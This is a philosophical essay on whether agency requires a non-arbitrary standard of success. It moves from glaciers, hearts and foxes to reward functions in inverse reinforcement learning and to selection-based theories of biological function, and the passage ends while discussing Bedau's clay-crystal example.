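# Standards of Success as a Criterion for Agency in Organisms, Organs, Physical Systems and Machines

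## Glaciers, hearts and organisms as test cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a general definition of an agent as a being that can act, and of agency as the exercise of that capacity. This definition leaves open which things can act. Adult humans can, but opinions differ on bacteria, plants, thermostats and computer programs. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have all looked for a principle to sort such cases. One proposed principle is that an agent does things that can succeed or fail by a standard that applies because of facts about the agent, regardless of what an observer wants from it.

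### The three cases

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, introduces the principle with a glacier, a heart and a living organism.

A glacier slides downhill, grinds the rock beneath it and carries rubble into the valley. It interacts with its surroundings on a huge scale, but it has no aims and nothing it is supposed to do, so it can't do anything badly. The owner of a ski resort may be glad when the glacier grows because growth is good for the resort, but nothing about the ice makes that growth a success for the glacier.

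A heart can perform its biological function, pumping blood, well or badly. One that quivers without moving any blood fails. Yet a heart is not an agent. Butlin treats this as obvious and gives no argument for it, so the example persuades only readers who agree.

Butlin considers organisms at least candidates for agency, because much of what they do is purposeful or functional. He does not conclude that they are all agents. For example, the flowers of the scarlet gilia plant change colour at the height of summer, but he finds it unappealing to call the plant an agent for that reason.

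From these cases he concludes that norm-governed activity is necessary but not sufficient for agency, since many things that are not agents also engage in it. An activity is norm-governed when at least one non-arbitrary standard of success applies to it. A standard is non-arbitrary when it applies because of facts about the system, such as its history or organisation, and not merely because an observer chose it.

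Butlin concludes that a standard of success is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The heart shows that it is not sufficient, because the heart has a standard but is not an agent. The glacier has neither a standard nor agency, which is consistent with the necessity claim but does not prove it. A single agent whose activity had no standard would refute that claim. Butlin finds some support for necessity in the idea that agents pursue goals. If they do, we can always assess their activity by whether it helps to achieve those goals.

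Several conditions can also be individually necessary but sufficient only together. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an agent must meet three such conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by a norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm because it meets a need of the kitten's body, but the kitten fails the second condition because its mother does the warming. The tremors of Parkinson's disease fail the third condition because, although the patient's own body produces them, no norm regulates them.

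### What "norm" means here

Butlin uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of correctness or of better and worse performance. Some norms are all-or-nothing, as when a key either opens a lock or does not, and others come in degrees, as when a heart pumps weakly. In ordinary use, the word has at least three other associations, each of which can mislead.

Moral rules are the most obvious standards, but the "should" in "The heart should pump blood" isn't moral, since nobody blames a heart for stopping. In *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function*, a published conversation between Ramana, Steve and John, one speaker separates "the engineer's 'should'" from the strategist's and the preacher's, and wishes that they were different words. The engineer's "should" fits hearts because it concerns how a thing is meant to work and carries no praise, blame or duty.

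A norm also differs from what is statistically normal. Eckert (2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, the statement that human beings have 32 teeth. Many people have fewer because of age, accident or genetic malformation. But the statement expresses a standard of normal development for the species, so counting people's teeth would not refute it. Similarly, if an epidemic weakened most of the hearts in a population, the typical heart there would be a bad one. A regularity can also exist without a standard. Most of the world's glaciers are shrinking, so a growing one is unusual, but it isn't defective.

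Laws of nature also differ from norms in that nothing can break them. Planets cannot "fail" to follow them, as Barandiaran and colleagues put it, whereas something that acts under a norm can fall short of it. A speaker in the *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* makes a similar point about rules in general, using the example of a system that snaps a wrongly moved card back to where it was. The speaker suggests that if a player cannot break the rule, there is plausibly no normativity at all. The laws of physics apply equally to a healthy heart and a fibrillating one, so the difference between pumping well and pumping badly has to come from something more specific than physical law. Philosophers have looked for the source of this difference mainly in histories of selection and in what a living thing must do to go on existing.

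### Functions and goals

The heart and the whole animal are subject to different kinds of norms. A function is what a part, trait or product is supposed to do, and failing to do it is malfunction. A goal is an outcome that sets the standard for the activity of a whole system rather than one of its parts.

A fox may pounce on a vole and miss even though its heart, eyes and legs all performed their functions perfectly. Another fox, with a damaged leg, may catch its vole. A full list of which parts worked and which did not would therefore not show whether the hunt succeeded. One can judge that only by what the animal as a whole was trying to do.

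Butlin describes having a function and having a goal as two different ways to be subject to norms, and he ties agency to having a goal. He holds that systems with goals also have features with functions, but that many things with functions, such as the heart, have no goals. He argues that the same is true of a program trained only to label photographs, which performs the function of classifying images without pursuing anything. His theory that goals come from a particular kind of learning or selection is one of several attempts to explain what distinguishes systems with goals from things that have only functions.

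A system can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to act with an aim in view. Barandiaran and colleagues treat "norm" and "goal" as interchangeable in the simplest cases. This is harmless for a bacterium considered as a whole, but it would obscure the difference between the fox and its heart.

### Between the acid and the person

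Minimal agency is the least a thing must have or do to count as an agent. It does not require reflection, language or responsibility. Human beings make plans, work together, feel emotions and think about their own motives. Butlin remarks that none of this seems essential to being an agent, though much of the philosophy of agency deals with these things.

The older tradition in the philosophy of action starts from the human case. Its standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces in its modern form to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains action in terms of intentional action, which it links closely to acting for a reason. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as your action only because you turned on the light intentionally. A causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work adds that the right mental states, such as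 beliefs and desires, must cause the movement in the right way.

The causal theory requires attitudes that a bacterium is unlikely to have. Davidson himself held that only human beings have them, because he thought they require language. One response is that the theory is too demanding as an account of agency in general. Another is that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. The second response makes the theory compatible with minimal agency, but the theory then does not explain where the simpler kinds begin. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, identifies the same difficulty, noting that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms.

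In its broadest use, the word "agent" covers almost everything. Chemists call acid a corrosive agent, geologists call ice an agent of erosion, and supermarkets sell cleaning agents. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, defend this usage as literal. For them, an agent is something that makes things happen, and acid that dissolves zinc has and exercises the power to do so. It is not up to the acid whether the zinc dissolves, but they argue that this shows only that the acid cannot choose, not that it has no power. In their view, the man who drops the zinc into the acid is also literally an agent, but of a different kind, because he can choose whether to use his powers and can choose for a reason.

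In this usage the glacier, the heart and the fox are all agents, so it cannot draw the distinction Butlin wants. It need not contradict him, because Alvarez and Hyman are asking what has the power to bring about events, while Butlin is asking which of those things can do well or badly as agents. Their main division is between things that choose for reasons and things that do not, which groups a creature incapable of voluntary action with the acid. Minimal agency would divide that second group further, excluding acid and ice but perhaps including some very simple animals. From here on, "agent" has this narrower meaning unless the context is plainly chemical or geological.

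### Where the question arose

Biologists came to the question from the study of function. Desmond and Huneman describe how philosophers of biology settled on explaining the functions of traits by natural selection, and how a more robust "agential approach" has gained influence in recent decades. Its supporters hold that one can understand an organism's behaviour only through the goals of the organism as a whole, and not by treating it as a collection of genes or traits. They therefore need to explain which things have such goals, and why organisms have them when organs do not.

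In artificial intelligence, the word "agent" spread faster than agreement about its meaning. Barandiaran and colleagues collected definitions from the 1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook applied the term to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The computer scientist Pattie Maes required a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Barandiaran and colleagues object that most such definitions rely on words like "perception", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions do little to settle whether a small wheeled robot is an agent simply because it can move around an arena. Styger, van der Wal and Russo take a longer list from the textbook's 2021 edition, in which artificial agents operate autonomously, persist over a long period, adapt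 to change, and create and pursue goals, but "goal" is still unexplained.

Arguments about artificial agents often use two technical terms, policy and reward. A policy is a rule that gives a system's output, or the probabilities of its outputs, for each input or state. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A game-playing program's policy might be to move left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent when shown a certain picture. Reward is a number that a learning system receives after its outputs, and that its learning rule tends to increase over time. The number can be positive, negative or zero, and the word implies no pleasure or wanting. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. Its input was the pixels on the screen, its outputs were joystick moves, and its reward came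 from the game score. Training changed its policy so that the total score tended to rise. An ordinary thermostat has a policy but receives no reward, because it gets no feedback that changes its rule.

Researchers train systems like DQN by reinforcement learning, and they call the system an "agent" and its outputs "actions". These terms are conventions of the field's mathematics, and they may or may not match the distinction that philosophers and biologists want to draw.

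### What the cases leave open

Of the three original cases, the thermostat is hard to classify. It has a sensor and a switch and seems able to fail, yet few people want to call it an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) states the common intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and has no inner workings with which to evaluate alternatives. But the problem extends beyond thermostats. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. We can also describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and on that description it never fails. If all such descriptions are equally good, the glacier has a standard of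 success too, and so does not differ from the heart in that respect.

A defender of Butlin's principle therefore has several questions to answer:

- What facts about a heart or an animal make a standard apply to it, when an observer can invent a standard for anything?
- Could something be an agent even though its activity answered to no standard of success?
- What does an animal have, beyond a standard, that its heart lacks?
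- When a designer sets the standard, as with the thermostat, does it count as a standard for the device or only for the designer?
- Which trained neural networks, language models and AI agents, if any, fall on the same side of the line as the animal?

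## What makes a standard of success non-arbitrary

An observer who wants to credit a thing with success can always find a standard that it meets. Reinforcement learning supplies a recipe. Take any policy π, where π(s) is the output that the system gives in state s. Then define a reward function R, which assigns a number to each combination of a state s and an output a:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

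The system receives a reward of 1 at every step for doing what it does. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the system's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A system that departed from π at the third step would lose the 0.81 and could reach at most 9.19. No policy can beat π, whatever π is. A thermostat that heats a hot room and lets a cold one freeze is therefore optimal under the reward written for it, and so is a boulder whose only output is to lie still.

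Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward to show how little can be inferred from behaviour about what a system is pursuing. They combine it with a "planner", a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A greedy planner, which picks the output with the highest reward in each state, turns R into π. If every sign is reversed, the system gets −1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. A planner that picks the output with the lowest reward then produces π again, but the total is −10, the lowest possible score. The same behaviour therefore counts as complete success or complete failure, depending on the description. They also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so a fox that catches voles could be described as succeeding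 at hunting or as failing to avoid meat.

A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, in any reasonable programming language, the trivial descriptions are among the simplest, and reversing all the signs in a description adds almost nothing to its length. They also argue, less formally, that the description most people would find sensible is more complicated than the trivial ones. They conclude that people who agree about each other's aims must share "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation.

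Ng and Russell (2000) had already described the underlying problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which studied how to infer reward from behaviour. They called it "degeneracy": a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This may help an engineer, but the reward R already separates π from its rivals by giving no reward for any departure from π.

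More evidence can narrow the choice, given certain assumptions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider systems that balance reward against a bonus for keeping their choices random. If such a system pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. This result assumes that the system has a reward and pursues it competently in the specified way. Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume competence, and without that assumption no number of environments is enough to identify the reward.

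The recipe also covers policies that involve chance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version that assigns a reward of 0 to any output the policy ever produces and −1 to the rest. Every policy is optimal under some reward of this kind, but only a policy without randomness is uniquely optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If reward depends only on the current situation and move, no reward makes that the uniquely best policy, since always playing rock would score just as well. The random player still gets a perfect score, so this limit doesn't make success harder to achieve.

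A defender of Butlin's principle therefore has to exclude these invented rewards from what counts as a standard.

### The possibility of failure

One restriction is that a thing must be able to fall short of its standard. The planets in Barandiaran and colleagues' example do not meet this condition because they cannot "fail" to obey the laws of nature. Fix's *The Error Condition* states the restriction for human action, holding that a principle is a norm for what I do only if I can err with respect to it. Unlike a description, a norm still holds when something does not conform to it. If fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, the supposed law is false. But if a driver on Route 66 keeps to the left, American traffic law is still in force and the driver is in the wrong.

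The meaning of "can" here is less clear. *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (Lavin 2004) distinguishes several readings, which Fix sets out. The logical reading requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle. The imperatival reading adds that the agent must be able to perform such an action. Its weak version accepts any source of error, including a mistaken belief, while its strong version requires that the agent be able to go wrong in a specifically practical way. Christine Korsgaard, whom Lavin takes as his main opponent, holds that a rational being must be able to disobey any principle that binds it.

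Lavin objects that Korsgaard's requirement makes perfect rationality impossible, because a being that could only act correctly would be subject to no norms. He adds that if the capacity to act were partly a capacity to violate a principle, it would be hard to see why having that capacity committed anyone to following the principle. Fix thinks this objection reaches further than Lavin realised, and traces the problem to the idea that going wrong is a separate activity. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 has used the ability to add, but badly. The answer would have been correct if they had been dividing. Getting a sum wrong takes no extra ability, and the activity the person is engaged in determines which answer is right.

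The logical reading seems to be enough for minimal agency. A heart that never missed a beat in a long life would still have pumped well, and it would be odd to say that it had no standard of success because it was too reliable. It is enough that hearts in general can fibrillate. The distinction between practical errors and mistaken beliefs doesn't clearly apply to a heart or a bacterium.

Some of the support for the requirement in ethics does not apply to these simpler cases either. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a dissertation, denies that the nature of rules can justify the requirement. It relies instead on P. F. Strawson's "reactive attitudes", such as the resentment people feel towards someone who wrongs them. People do not resent a heart, so for hearts and bacteria the case for the requirement has to rest on the contrast between gravity and traffic law.

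The requirement that failure be possible also allows a standard that somebody makes up in advance. Suppose that an observer writes down the reward R for a working thermostat in January, listing its output at every temperature. In March a wire comes loose and the heater stays off in the cold. The thermostat now scores 0 by the January list, so it was able to fail. Failure is impossible only if the observer rewrites the list after every change, so that π always means whatever the device currently does. The requirement therefore rules out laws of nature and standards that are continually revised to match behaviour.

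### Independence from the observer

A second test, for made-up standards, is to vary only what observers want while keeping the system, its history, its organisation and its surroundings the same. If the verdict changes, the standard belongs to the observers. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise insist that a norm has to come from the nature of the agent itself, so it is not enough for observers to judge a system's behaviour by their own scientific, artistic or ethical norms. They treat a clock as clearly observer-dependent, because which parts belong to it "as a clock" depends on someone using it to measure time.

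The test is where a standard comes from, and people may have to discover what the standard is. They can disagree about what an organ is for, investigate, and find that one of them was wrong. But the owner of the ski resort has nothing to discover about whether the glacier ought to grow.

A worked example shows how the two tests come apart. The mass balance of a glacier is the difference between what it gains and what it loses over a year. One can express it in metres of water equivalent, the depth of water that the snow and ice would form if they melted and spread evenly over the glacier's area. Take a glacier that gains 1.2 metres from snowfall and loses 1.7 metres, mainly to melting. (The figures are invented.) Its balance is

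1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 metres.

If that continued, a glacier holding an average of 50 metres of water equivalent would be gone in a century.

A glaciologist may call a glacier's balance of −0.5 poor health, while a shipping firm that hopes for an ice-free fjord may welcome it. They agree on the figure and on what will happen if the loss continues. The glaciologist's standard might be that the balance should not fall below zero, and the firm's that it should. Depending on the weather, the glacier can fail to meet either standard, so both pass the possibility-of-failure test. Neither passes the independence test, because replacing the glaciologist with the firm reverses the verdict without any change in the ice.

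Zero is a non-arbitrary point on the scale because it separates growth from shrinkage regardless of what anyone wants. But a real boundary between two conditions does not make either one better, and the figures give no reason to prefer the glaciologist's verdict to the firm's. The glacier's own persistence might provide such a reason, but only if self-maintenance can create standards.

The heart seems different. A poisoner may welcome a victim's fibrillation as much as the shipping firm welcomes the melting, but the poisoner wants the heart to *fail*. He and the victim's doctor judge the heart by the same standard, though only the doctor wants the heart to meet it. The firm need not think that the glacier is failing at anything. This contrast is only suggestive, because it relies on how people talk, and people also talk about the health of glaciers. A proper argument would have to identify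 the fact about the heart that supports the verdict that it is failing, and show that the glacier has no equivalent.

### Dennett's intentional stance

One can also deny that any standard is independent of observers. The best-known view of this kind is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Abel and colleagues summarise his three ways of understanding a system: by its physical properties (the physical stance), by its design and purpose (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Roughly, some systems count as agents because the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand them. Since desires involve goals, a system would then have a standard of success when it is useful to describe it as wanting something.

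The requirement that a goal help predict behaviour limits which goals we can usefully attribute to something. A rock's path depends on the slope and the rock's shape, and adding that the rock wants to reach the valley doesn't improve the prediction. But if a vole disappears under a log, someone who thinks the fox is after it can expect the fox to dig, circle or wait without knowing anything about the fox's nerves. The thermostat is in between, because "it wants the room at 19 degrees" correctly predicts the switching, but so does an ordinary account of how the device works.

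The reward R is useless for predicting what the system does, because writing R down requires already knowing what the system does in every state. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume for the sake of argument that the observer knows the complete policy, whereas real observers see a small sample of behaviour and use goals to guess the rest.

Usefulness depends partly on the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule in the fox would gain nothing from treating it as a hunter. But for observers with ordinary information and computing power, whether the hunting description predicts better than its rivals is a factual question that they can get wrong. A goal attributed in this way depends on observers' abilities but not on their preferences, so it is much less arbitrary than the shipping firm's verdict on the glacier.

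The intentional stance has more trouble with failure. A fox with a brain injury might always land half a metre to the left of its prey. We would predict its jumps most accurately by assigning it the goal of landing there, and by that standard it never misses. To say that it keeps failing to catch voles, we have to appeal to something besides the best prediction of where it will land, such as its hunger or what it did before the injury. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who infer people's preferences from their choices: failing to achieve a goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. A follower of Dennett can reply that the intentional stance should cover the whole animal over a long period, including what it does after it misses. That version of the view is better, but it relies more on facts about the fox and less on what is convenient for the person describing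 it.

Another difficulty arises if standards always depend on a describer. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that if an observer has to decide where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, something must also separate the observer from its surroundings, and so on without end. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact's identity is only on loan. Their argument concerns boundaries, but a similar one applies to standards. If the glacier's standard comes from the glaciologist's purposes, those purposes must also come from somewhere. A follower of Dennett could reply that people interpret themselves and one another and that no one has to come first. That reply is acceptable if the aim is useful prediction, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of how anything could go well or badly for an animal before there were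 describers.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues reach a similar position from reinforcement learning. They take the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and split the last into having a goal and adapting outputs to inputs in pursuit of it. They argue that judging whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system does not settle. They call the set of four choices a "reference frame".

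A system can have more than one possible boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with that choice. The source of an action can also depend on how the system is modelled. Formal methods for finding agents in a causal model give different answers depending on which variables the modeller includes, even though the difference between a bird flapping its wings and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball looks obvious. Observers may also disagree about adaptation, since one may count every change of output as adaptive while another may see a rule that always gives the same output for the same input as fixed, and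 so not adaptive.

Their argument about goals bears most directly on standards of success, and it has four steps:

1. One can describe every system that has outputs as if it were pursuing a goal.
2. Behaviour alone does not show which goal, because many reward functions fit it, including one that pays zero for everything.
3. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, an observer needs an additional principle, such as a preference for simplicity or Dennett's appeal to usefulness.
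4. The choice of that principle is arbitrary.

Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning supports the first two steps, and the third follows if behaviour is the only evidence. But the fourth does not follow from the third, because some principles for answering a question may be better than others even if no one can answer it without a principle. Biologists need a principle to classify whales, and ancestry is a better one than body shape, even though nothing about whales themselves settles the choice. Abel and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which ways of selecting a frame are defensible, and they propose to compare them. If such a comparison can favour one way over another,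 the choice is not arbitrary in the sense that would make the glacier and the heart equivalent.

The second step is also narrow, because it concerns only inputs and outputs. If waves happened to push water through a channel in coastal rock in exactly the rhythm of a heartbeat, the channel might match a heart perfectly as a pump, but it would have a different history and no body would depend on it. In Butlin's sense, a non-arbitrary standard draws on facts like these, so showing that a system's behaviour fits many goals does not yet show that all the facts about the system fit many goals. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly place more trust in judgements about agency based on a system's internal organisation than in those based on behaviour alone.

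Abel and colleagues could answer that deciding to count history or organisation as relevant is also part of the frame. This is correct, but it makes the decision no weaker than any other theoretical commitment. Showing that no reason favours history or organisation over the wishes of a shipping firm would support their stronger conclusion, but they do not show this.

### Relative but not arbitrary

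Something can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of taste. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100 is travelling at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and both speeds are matters of fact. Driving rules are relative to a country and also conventional, since people could have chosen the other side of the road. But someone who drives on the left of Route 66 is making a mistake, whatever the passengers would prefer. A relative standard does not hold from every point of view. It is also arbitrary when nothing about the system gives us a reason to choose one frame over another, as with the two verdicts on the glacier.

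The comparison with physics has a limit. Physicists have rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, so two observers can check that they are describing the same motion. Abel and colleagues have not yet provided such rules for agency. Until somebody does, two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may have different frames in the physicist's sense, or they may mean different things by "agent".

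A standard could also be relative to the system itself. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, calls this view internal perspectivalism and contrasts it with external perspectivalism, on which a part's function depends on an outsider's point of view, such as that of the scientist who studies it. He brings in a perspective because the facts about a system can fit several standards at once. He imagines mice whose hearing has become tuned, over many generations, to the band of sound in which the local hawks are loudest. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if it evolved to detect hawks, but not if it evolved to detect predators that are loud in that band, and the evolutionary history fits both descriptions.

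Winning argues that the organism's own mechanisms set the standard. Even an organism without a nervous system responds to some differences and ignores others, and some of its mechanisms detect when a part is performing badly and act against it. Whatever those mechanisms treat as bad performance is bad performance for that system. A perspective in this sense needs no mind, and it does not change with scientists' interests, so the standard is relative but still passes the test of independence. However, monitoring mechanisms can apparently make mistakes too. An immune system that attacks healthy tissue is treating that tissue as something to be eliminated. If the body's own reactions define failure, some further fact has to explain why the attack is at fault and not the tissue.

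## Standards that come from a history of selection

An immune system's history could determine what counts as success or failure for it. Immune systems spread among animals because they destroyed infections, and one that attacked healthy tissue harmed the animal that had it. If an organ's standard comes from the effect that explains why animals have it, an attack on healthy tissue is a failure even when every mechanism in the body responds to it as it would to a success. Butlin relies on a version of this idea, holding that a thing's origins in selection or learning can set the standards for what it does now. He calls the idea one of the most powerful in modern philosophy of mind.

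### How the heart could get its function

On the selection account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of it. For the heart, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Some distant ancestors of today's animals had a pulsing vessel that moved fluid around the body better than their rivals' vessels did.
2. Better circulation helped those animals to survive and reproduce.
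3. Their offspring inherited the vessel, so it spread and persisted.
4. Today's hearts exist because earlier ones pumped, so pumping is what a heart is supposed to do.

The first three steps are ordinary biology. Only the fourth introduces a standard, and philosophers disagree about whether it follows from the others.

A small advantage is enough to produce the third step. Suppose 1 per cent of a large population has the better vessel, and its owners leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others leave. The ratio of owners to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. After 100 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, to roughly 139 to 1, so more than 99 per cent of the population has the vessel. If the vessel made no difference to reproduction, we would expect its share to stay at about 1 per cent.

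Real selection is often more complicated, because a trait's advantage can depend on how common the trait is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Christie and colleagues argue that such complications are widespread, so simple cases are a poor basis for a theory of function. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), the philosopher Justin Garson requires only that a trait's effects partly explain why it exists. About 1 per cent of male ruffs (wading birds) look like females, and selection may keep the form that rare. Its unusual features can still have functions, because their effects help to explain why the form exists at all.

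Hearts also make a sound, and every ancestor whose heart pumped well had a heart that thumped. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that helps separate the two effects. Balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* their smallness, since a small red ball would also have got through. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping, since a silent heart that pumped would have served an animal just as well and a noisy heart that moved no blood would have been useless. The thump is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

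The account also explains how a heart can have a function that it fails to perform. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, because all three depend on the past. A fibrillating heart is still supposed to pump because it has the same ancestry as a healthy one, even though its present state prevents it from pumping properly. Robert Cummins's rival account of 1975 identifies a part's function with what the part contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On that account, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a heart that cannot sustain life because it has a hole in it lacks the function of sustaining life. Cummins accepts this result, but it means that the damaged heart is not failing to perform its function.

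Paul Sheldon Davies argues that the selection account has the same problem. If something counts as a heart only if it has the capacity that selection favoured, then something that cannot pump is not a heart and does not have a heart's function. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, responds by adding a condition about structure to the way historical accounts sort traits into kinds. A fibrillating heart still has the chambers and valves of a heart, so it still counts as one. An organ that never developed much of this structure would be harder to classify.

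### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

It seems odd to explain a trait by its effects, since a zebra must have stripes before they can deter a fly. Garson's *The Strangeness of Functions* (2019) discusses this puzzle, which philosophers call backwards causation. The selection account solves it by citing the effects that stripes had in earlier zebras. The biologist Tim Caro, who thinks that stripes are for deterring biting flies, therefore collected data on where tsetse flies and predators had lived in the past. His hypothesis would have been wrong if there had been no flies where stripes evolved. Other biologists have proposed that stripes are instead for camouflage, cooling the animal or drawing herds together.

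The modern form of the account began in 1973 with the philosopher Larry Wright's proposal that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The formula did not mention selection, and Wright wanted it to cover artefacts as well as organs.

Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, since he would otherwise have mended it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break, so both of Wright's conditions hold. But nobody thinks the break is *for* releasing gas, or that it would be malfunctioning if something plugged it.

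Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this result by requiring a history of selection. In Millikan's 1984 theory, a thing has the basic kind of function only if it belongs to a "reproductively established family", roughly a line of items copied from earlier ones. Hearts belong to such a line because the genes for them are inherited. The break in the hose was not copied from anything and has not been copied since.

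One objection to this repair is that William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616 without knowing anything about natural selection. Neander answers that she is analysing the concept modern biologists use. Millikan complains that many writers simply assume the task is to analyse a concept. She aims instead to say what functions are, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. People could recognise water long before they knew its composition, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what made it one. His example is therefore evidence against a theory of what the word "function" has always meant, but not against Millikan's theory.

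A defender also has to decide how much selection the account requires. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller 1998) distinguishes a strong version, which requires that the trait was selected over rivals, from a weak version, which requires only that the trait's effects helped ancestors to reproduce and so to pass it on. If every animal in the earlier example had the better vessel from the start, the vessel would still have a function under the weak version, but under the strong version it would have none until a worse variant appeared and was selected against.

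A trait's function can change over time. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. Several philosophers therefore define a trait's function by recent selection only, though critics object that "recent" is too vague to settle when a trait gains or loses a function.

### Learning and persistence as sources of functions

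Effects also determine what lasts in processes other than natural selection. If a caged rat runs, jumps and presses a lever, and only the lever brings food, it will come to press the lever more often. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016), Garson accepts the common view that such trial-and-error learning creates functions. He also argues that selection can create functions without copying. Connections between brain cells do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Their effects explain why the surviving connections are there, just as the effects of stripes explain why zebras have them. A surviving connection can also later fail to have the effect that preserved it. Garson concludes that anyone who accepts the selection account for the stripes should accept it for the connections too.

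Garson's generalised theory defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's "differential reproduction" or "differential retention" in a population. He defines a population as a group of individuals that affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. This excludes cases such as rocks on a beach, where the soft ones wear away first and the hard ones remain because they are hard. Without this restriction, the theory would seem to give the rocks' hardness a function, yet no one would say that a hard rock malfunctions when it erodes.

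The definition also deals with a version of Boorse's case in which twenty hoses leak in separate buildings, each with its own technician. A break remains if it releases enough gas to knock the technician out; otherwise the technician mends it. The gas explains which breaks last, but no break affects another's chance of lasting, so the breaks do not form a population. The beach case is less clear, because stones grind against and shelter one another. The definition needs to specify what kind of influence counts, and how much is enough.

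Nicholas Shea defends a more plural view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, an outcome counts as a success for a system if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if something has stabilised that outcome because of its consequences. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive. Shea also allows for deliberate design, which raises separate questions about whose standard it is. A fox's pounce might have a function because pouncing fed its ancestors, because this particular fox improved with practice, or because earlier catches kept the fox alive to pounce again.

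These sources can set conflicting standards. If a rat learns to press a lever for a drug that slowly kills it, pressing the lever succeeds by the standard that comes from learning, but it does nothing to keep the rat alive. Both facts hold regardless of what any observer wants. A pluralist therefore has to give up the idea that each activity has exactly one non-arbitrary standard, and say which standard applies when we ask how the rat is doing.

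### Clay crystals

Mark Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, challenged the claim that a history of selection is enough to give something a function. His example is a population of crystals that undergoes natural selection in a lifeless world. Clay is the usual illustration. A clay crystal grows from minerals dissolved in water, and new layers may repeat the flaws in the layers below. Pieces break off and start new crystals. If a flaw makes crystals grow or break up faster, it will become more common. The crystals meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, pass on their flaws and multiply at different rates, but it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for a crystal.

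Garson's definition of a population does not exclude this case, because crystals that draw on the same supply of minerals affect one another's chances. He also cannot easily dismiss it as fanciful, because he mentions clay crystals as a realistic case and gives more weight to intuitions about realistic cases than to intuitions about science fiction.

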